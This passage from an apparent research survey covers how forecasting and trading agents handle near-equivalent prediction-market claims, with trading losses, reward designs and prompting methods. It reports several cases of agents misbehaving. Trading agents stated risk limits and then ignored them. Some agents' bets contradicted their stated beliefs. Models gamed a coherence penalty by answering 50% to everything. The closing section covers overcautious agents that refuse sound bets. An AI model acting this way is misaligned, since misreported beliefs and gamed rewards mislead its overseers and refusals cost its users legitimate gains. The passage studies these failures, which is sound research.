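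The two studies differ in models, subjects and tests, so they don't show that newer models have solved the problem. Their results mean that asking an agent how often the claims diverge isn't enough, because its bets may not match its answer.

### Losses in other markets

Studies of agents that trade cryptocurrencies and stocks show how much money agents can lose without misreading any contract. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their company ran. One fleet traded perpetual futures (bets on a price with no expiry date), mostly with simulated money. Between 8 June and 26 July 2026, it lost $217,000 after fees and would have lost $148,000 without them, so fees made up about a third of the loss.

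Position size and the timing of exits were larger problems. The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times their collateral, whether the market was calm or volatile. The exchange closed 3.2% of positions because losses had used up the collateral, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. About 43% of positions gained at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but nearly half of those still closed at a loss.

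In one experiment, the agents behaved like the forecasters that mention an exception and then override it. The fleet's developers tried requiring agents to state how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened positions, but they chose the same stakes. Barton and colleagues conclude that limits must be built into the system that places orders.

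Weak forecasts are a more basic explanation for stock-trading agents' poor returns. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market. No run had a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad styles of stock would explain. The stocks the agents chose did about as well as random stocks from the same sector. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single run's profit or loss is weak evidence of skill.

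Wang also found that a mistake in building the test can create a false profit. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the data matched each headline to that day's closing price. This matching treated every headline published on the day of a trade as if it had been published before the trade, but many had come out after the close. When the rule could use headlines only after publication, it lost 0.067% per trade.

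### A log that could show the cost

To measure how much an agent loses by treating two claims as one, researchers would need to know what it believed about both claims when it placed each bet, which a record of profits and losses doesn't show. In an invented example, YES contracts cost 60 cents, and an agent buys five for every percentage point by which its forecast exceeds the price. It gives the event in the title an 80% chance but ignores a 5% chance that the event will happen and the contract will still resolve No, so it buys 100 contracts instead of 75. If the event happens and the contract resolves No, the agent loses $60. Only $15 of this comes from ignoring the 5% chance, because an agent that understood the rules would still have bought 75 contracts and lost $45.

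The bets where the claims agree also count. In this example YES is really worth 75 cents, so buying 100 contracts earns more on average than buying 75, at greater risk. Adding up only the losses on divergences would therefore overstate the cost. A usable log would need to hold, for every bet:

- the full resolution criteria in force at that moment;
- the agent's probabilities for the event in the title and for the contract resolving Yes, from separate sessions;
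- the price, the quantity available, the fees, the stake and the bankroll;
- every later change to the position;
- what happened to the event in the title and how the contract settled, with someone who cannot see the bets judging the former.

It should also cover contracts that the agent considered and rejected, since it may have avoided some of them because it understood the rules.

With these records, a researcher could subtract the fees, compare each early exit with holding to settlement, and recalculate the stake from the agent's own probabilities. The researcher could then rerun each decision with the difference between the claims spelled out and measure how much the agent changes its bet. Multiplying each change in stake by the contract's profit or loss, then adding up the results, would give an estimate of what overlooking the difference cost.

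The log would have to be long, because even if 2% of contracts diverged from their titles, a trial the size of the Kalshi pilot would include only two or three such contracts on average. The 94,453 archived forecasts are a better place to start, and Gu and colleagues have released the data. Someone could take the bets where a model disagreed most with the market, read each contract's rules, and count how many forecasts fit the title better than the rules.

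## How training and prompting could keep the distinction

A forecaster could learn how often two claims diverge by forecasting many such pairs and seeing how they resolve. If the claims diverge 1% of the time, it needs about 300 resolved pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one divergence. If the divergences are equally likely to go in either direction, it needs about 730 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one in each direction.

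Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a 99% chance that two claims will agree does slightly worse on each pair that agrees than one who gives 100%, so every result favors the overconfident forecaster until a pair diverges. Over 100 pairs with one divergence, the 99% forecaster loses a total of 0.0099 on the 99 agreements and gains 0.0199 on the divergence, relative to the 100% forecaster.

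Models learn from batches of questions, and a batch may contain no divergence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on batches of 256 questions. Suppose one question in twenty had concerned a pair of claims that diverge 1% of the time. About seven in eight batches would have contained no divergence, and each of those would have pushed the model towards certainty. Cleaning the data probably removes some divergences too. Chandak and colleagues had a language model discard questions without a definite, unambiguous answer, and a question can easily look ambiguous when its title and rules lead to different answers.

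### Rewards for honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. For forecasts, the reward is usually a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, which forecasters maximise on average by reporting their honest probabilities.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score, where lower is better, to train a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the average of seven runs scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before this training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

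One version of the training produced an error very similar to collapse. When asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" but answered 0.000. On another question it wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." In this version, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many of those were exactly 0 or 1.

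The extreme forecasts probably came from a step in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When Turtel and colleagues removed that division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

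Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out why the division distorts forecasts. It trains the model towards a shifted probability instead of the right one. Let *q* be the right probability of Yes and *p* the model's current forecast. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, if the sampled forecasts differ only slightly, their formula reduces to

shifted target = *qp* / (*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)).

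Suppose two contracts agree 98% of the time and the model already forecasts 98%. Training then pushes the forecast toward 99.96%, and this target rises with the forecast until both reach 100%. When the contracts agree, forecasts near 98% all get similar scores, so dividing by the small spread of those scores enlarges the training update. When the contracts diverge, the scores are about 49 times as spread out, so the division shrinks the update that matters most.

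Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025. Leaving out the division significantly improved the Brier and log scores. It did not significantly change how often the model's top answer was right, so a benchmark that counted only correct answers would not have shown the problem.

The full method trains the model to search for news and forecast each event on several dates. On 230 later events, it lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that runs to 2 because many of the questions had several options. With one forecast date per event, the score was 0.668. The extra dates turned 1,028 training events into 3,965 forecasting tasks but added no new outcomes. If every event had involved a pair of claims that diverge 1% of the time, the claims would have diverged in only about ten events.

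Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. The articles the trained model found improved other models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. This is encouraging for cases like the Iran sanctions forecast, where the agent found the exception but gave it too little weight.

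*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows why the log score can backfire as a reward when a model also chooses its answer, even though it punishes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. The paper's reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. A model that has a 20% chance of being right, and says so, earns 0.04 on average. With the log score instead, it would earn about −0.30, so it would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong, state 0% confidence and earn zero.

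A fixed yes/no question avoids that problem because the forecaster can't switch to an easier claim. Ye and colleagues trained with a log score, using a minimum probability to keep the penalty finite. But the minimum has to be well below the rate at which the claims diverge. With a 1% minimum, forecasts of 0% and 1% would get the same reward.

Damani and colleagues' Brier reward worked well on the kind of question the model had trained on. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, Qwen2.5-7B's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 after training with the Brier reward and 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets the gap was still 0.21, so calibration did not fully carry over to other kinds of question, and a model trained on election questions might still be poorly calibrated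 on questions about weather stations.

Chandak and colleagues report the only results here on related claims. They trained OpenForecaster 8B from Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, with a reward that combined correctness with a version of the Brier score. They then ran the ten consistency checks described earlier on both models. The table shows average violation scores for four of the checks, where lower is better.

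| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| "But" (includes one claim without the other) | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |

The "but" result is the most relevant because a model can improve on the paraphrase and consequence checks by treating different claims as the same. The overall gain on this measure is uncertain, since the main text reports a 44% improvement while the averages in the appendix show 15%.

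Better probabilities also don't guarantee careful research. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air, the agent's searches and other tool calls fell from 12.4 to 8.3 per forecast. Its Brier score improved on one benchmark and worsened on the other. An agent that reads less may be less likely to find out which weather station's readings settle a contract.

Market prices could provide a training signal for every pair, even those whose outcomes never diverge, because two contracts' prices can differ long before either resolves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction (2026)*, a survey, warns that prices also reflect traders' errors and thin trading. Many traders of Kalshi's contract about Khamenei seem to have missed the clause on death, so a model trained on those prices could have learned to miss it too.

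### Rewards for coherence

Coherence tests don't require outcomes, so they could provide a training signal even for rare divergences. Andrews and Sarkar propose penalizing a whole set of forecasts by the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book against it. They did not train a model this way, but Dragonevskiy (2026) did in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*.

Dragonevskiy argues that learning to predict text cannot by itself produce consistent probabilities. Suppose half the writers in a training set assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of the text in one style comes from those who assert it. A model that predicts the text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80% in that style and 20% in the opposite style. Training does not compare the two answers, so more data would not remove the gap.

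The experiments penalized Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, when its probabilities for a claim and its negation did not add up to 100%, or when it gave the same claim different probabilities in two question formats. Across four runs, the median profit a bettor could make from mismatches between a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of those runs, the model could no longer tell true from false on chains of simple inferences. It avoided the penalty either by answering 50% to everything or by giving confident, consistent answers that had little to do with the truth.

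Adding a Brier penalty on facts with known answers mostly solved this. Over ten runs, the median negation profit was 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the coherence penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard set in advance. The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where only two of four runs were healthy. Before this training, the 7B model was already close to certain on most questions, which made it look coherent.

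This method could train a model to collapse the distinction if the trainer labelled near-equivalent claims as equivalent. If the training pairs included the two New York temperature contracts, a model that correctly gave 52% and 55% would receive a penalty of 0.015, while one that gave 53% to both would receive none. The matches found by Gebele and Matthes would be a risky source of training pairs, because they prompted the model to overlook some differences.

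A possible safeguard comes from a variant of the experiment in which Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed penalty with a small network that had to find profitable inconsistencies itself. Half of its options were decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. The network learned to place about 75% of its bets on real inconsistencies. Near-equivalent pairs would be much harder decoys and would test whether the network could distinguish a true paraphrase from a close match.

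Training may also help agents whose bets do not match their stated beliefs. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model when its descriptions of its own behaviour matched what it did. In one task, the model learned to imitate biased random samplers and then had to report their biases. On new samplers, its reports explained 64% of the variation in its actual biases, up from 24% before the training. A similar reward could compare an agent's stated divergence rate with the rate its bets imply, but nobody appears to have tried this.

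### Pairs of questions that differ in one clause

A third kind of training would use pairs of nearly identical questions that resolve differently. Every pair would include answers that diverge, so the model wouldn't have to train on hundreds of examples to get one that does. No published study appears to have trained a forecaster this way.

Past events can supply the pairs. On 24 June 2025, "the high will reach 100°F" was false for Central Park and true for LaGuardia. Another pair comes from the Nigerian lecturers' strike, which began on 13 October and, as Liptay and colleagues report, was suspended by the union on 22 October. A question about a strike of at least seven days starting on or after 15 October therefore resolved No, but the same question with "on or after 13 October" would have resolved Yes.

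Researchers have tried similar training on other tasks. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges (2026)* describes training for models that check whether an answer meets a criterion. One model rewrites an answer so that the verdict should flip. Another compares the two versions in both orders, and the pair stays in the training data only if the two comparisons agree. *RePair (2026)* takes an item that a search system wrongly returned and edits only the detail that caused the mistake. A forecasting version would start from a contract that the agent misread and change only the clause it overlooked.

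Such pairs don't always help. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs (2026)*, adding contrasting pairs to ordinary training either gave no useful signal or made training fail, and only a purpose-built objective produced gains. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages (2026)* found that altered examples made models less robust in English at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to judging whether one contract implies another. The altered examples did help in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the training covered several languages.

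A model may also ignore the changed clause. *Rethinking RL Evaluation (2025)* gives examples in which fine-tuned models answered from memory as if a problem's altered rule were the usual one. Recognising an open question can be hard too. *CoRE (2025)* gave models a short story and asked whether a described outcome was true, false or uncertain. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, GPT-4o scored about 0.8 for true and false outcomes but 0.46 for uncertain ones, where a small Llama model scored zero.

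Even if the training works, a model will overestimate the chance of a divergence if divergences are more common in its training data than in practice. Suppose half of the training pairs diverge, but only 1% do in practice. The odds of a divergence are then 99 times as high in training, so the model's estimates can be corrected by dividing their odds by 99. An estimate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes about 4%. Another solution is to use the selected pairs only to teach the model to read rules, with the relevant readings or dates supplied, and to teach it probabilities on a random sample of pairs.

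### What the better BTF-2 forecaster did differently

Some improvements need no retraining. The better forecaster in Liptay and colleagues' study, which scored 0.119 against the Opus 4.6 agent's 0.130, cost $1.68 per question instead of $0.55. The researchers list five methods that improve accuracy, without giving the settings or the effect of each:

- averaging several runs of the same agent;
- giving the agent forecasts for related questions;
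- correcting probabilities using past calibration curves;
- asking a longer-range version of the question first;
- finding and correcting biases in the agent's written reasoning.

Asking an agent to forecast related questions could reveal that it has given two different claims the same probability. Asking about a longer deadline first could also help, because the agent must then consider how the event might happen after the question's actual deadline.

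Liptay and colleagues also compared the forecasters' written rationales. They took ten habits associated with accurate human forecasting and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank them by prominence in each rationale. The table shows how often four of the habits ranked in the top three.

| Habit | Better forecaster | Opus 4.6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how the forecast could turn out wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% |
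| Allowing for wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% |

A pre-mortem, which means asking how a forecast could be wrong, is the habit most relevant to near-equivalent claims. For a hedged bet, the natural answer is that the contracts might resolve differently. But the comparison doesn't prove that pre-mortems improved the forecasts.

One problem is that the ranking is relative. Each rationale has exactly three top places, and hunting for information took one of them in almost every Opus 4.6 rationale. When it drops out, something else must take its place. The better forecaster also wrote in a set structure that the other agents did not use, and Liptay and colleagues say this probably affected the rankings. A single model call judged each final rationale without access to the research behind it.

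The accuracy gain could also have other causes. Averaging four ordinary agents' forecasts already lowered the Brier score to 0.125. That average separated likely events from unlikely ones as well as the better forecaster did, and was less accurate almost entirely because it was worse calibrated. Much of that difference could come from correcting probabilities with past calibration curves, without any change in reasoning. Liptay and colleagues add that the better forecaster may have been overfitted to these questions.

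The prompting results are mixed. A longer prompt with forecasting advice left the Opus 4.6 agent's score at 0.131. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from research summaries it had not gathered itself, the same prompt was associated with an improvement from 0.141 to 0.129. Researchers could test whether pre-mortems help by running an agent on the same frozen web pages with and without an instruction to write a pre-mortem, keeping everything else the same.

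### A prompt that lists the differences

A prompt for near-equivalent claims can be more specific than "consider how you might be wrong". This one has four steps:

1. Write out both claims in full, including the source, threshold, time period and rules for corrections or cancellation.
2. List the cases in which only A is true and those in which only B is true. Include a line for anything not on the list.
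3. Give each case a probability, making sure that no outcome counts twice.
4. Calculate the value of the bet or plan from those probabilities, then decide.

The earlier hedged bet on New York temperatures costs 0.96 for YES on Central Park (A) and NO on LaGuardia (B). An agent might produce this table for the bet. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Case | Only A true | Only B true |
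|---|---|---|
| The two highs fall on opposite sides of the threshold | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| The day's high comes in an hour that only one contract counts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One source corrects or misreports a reading | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anything else | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The expected profit is 0.04 + 0.015 − 0.035, or 0.02 per pair. The bet is still worth making, but the Kelly stake falls from the whole bankroll to a little under a third. The bet breaks even if "only B" has a probability of 5.5%, which isn't far from the estimate of 3.5%, so the agent should check the first row against past readings before betting.

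No one appears to have tested this procedure. The closest evidence comes from Andrews and Sarkar's experiments on stock returns with GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about an event and its opposite in one prompt made the answers more coherent, as did asking about every event at once. That supports estimating all the cases together. But telling the model to follow a set forecasting procedure, which started by counting past returns in each range, made its answers much less coherent, even though the steps were sensible.

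The agent may also complete the table and then ignore it, just as Barton and colleagues' trading agents stated risks and then ignored them. So ordinary software should calculate the stake from the table.

### Whether listing exceptions makes agents too cautious

Listing exceptions could lead an agent to overestimate how likely they are. If it names ten ways for two contracts to diverge and gives each a 1% chance because that seems small, the total is 10%, even if the true rate is 2%. Older models also tend to pull probabilities towards 50%, which would add to the error.

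An agent can limit this by estimating the total first. For the temperature contracts, it could count how often the two stations' highs fell on opposite sides of the threshold on days with a similar forecast, then divide that rate among the causes. Adding another cause would then reduce the share of the others instead of raising the total. The total should rise only for a reason the past record could not reflect, such as a recent rule change.

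Training can also make models reluctant to guess. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model with only their version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, so the model gains little by guessing. They then added a point for a correct answer, which raises the average for such a guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The model still earned the most by reporting its true confidence, so an agent can learn to make uncertain guesses without overstating its confidence in them.

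Too much caution reduces a betting agent's profit. If a pair costs 0.96, each sound bet earns 0.04 and each harmful divergence loses 0.96, so avoiding one loss is worth refusing at most 24 sound bets. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 pairs, of which ten will diverge harmfully and the rest will agree. Buying one of each would earn 30.00. If a prompt led the agent to avoid eight of the ten losses but also to refuse 300 sound bets, it would earn only 25.68. A test of the prompt should therefore count the sound bets the agent refuses as well as the losses it avoids.
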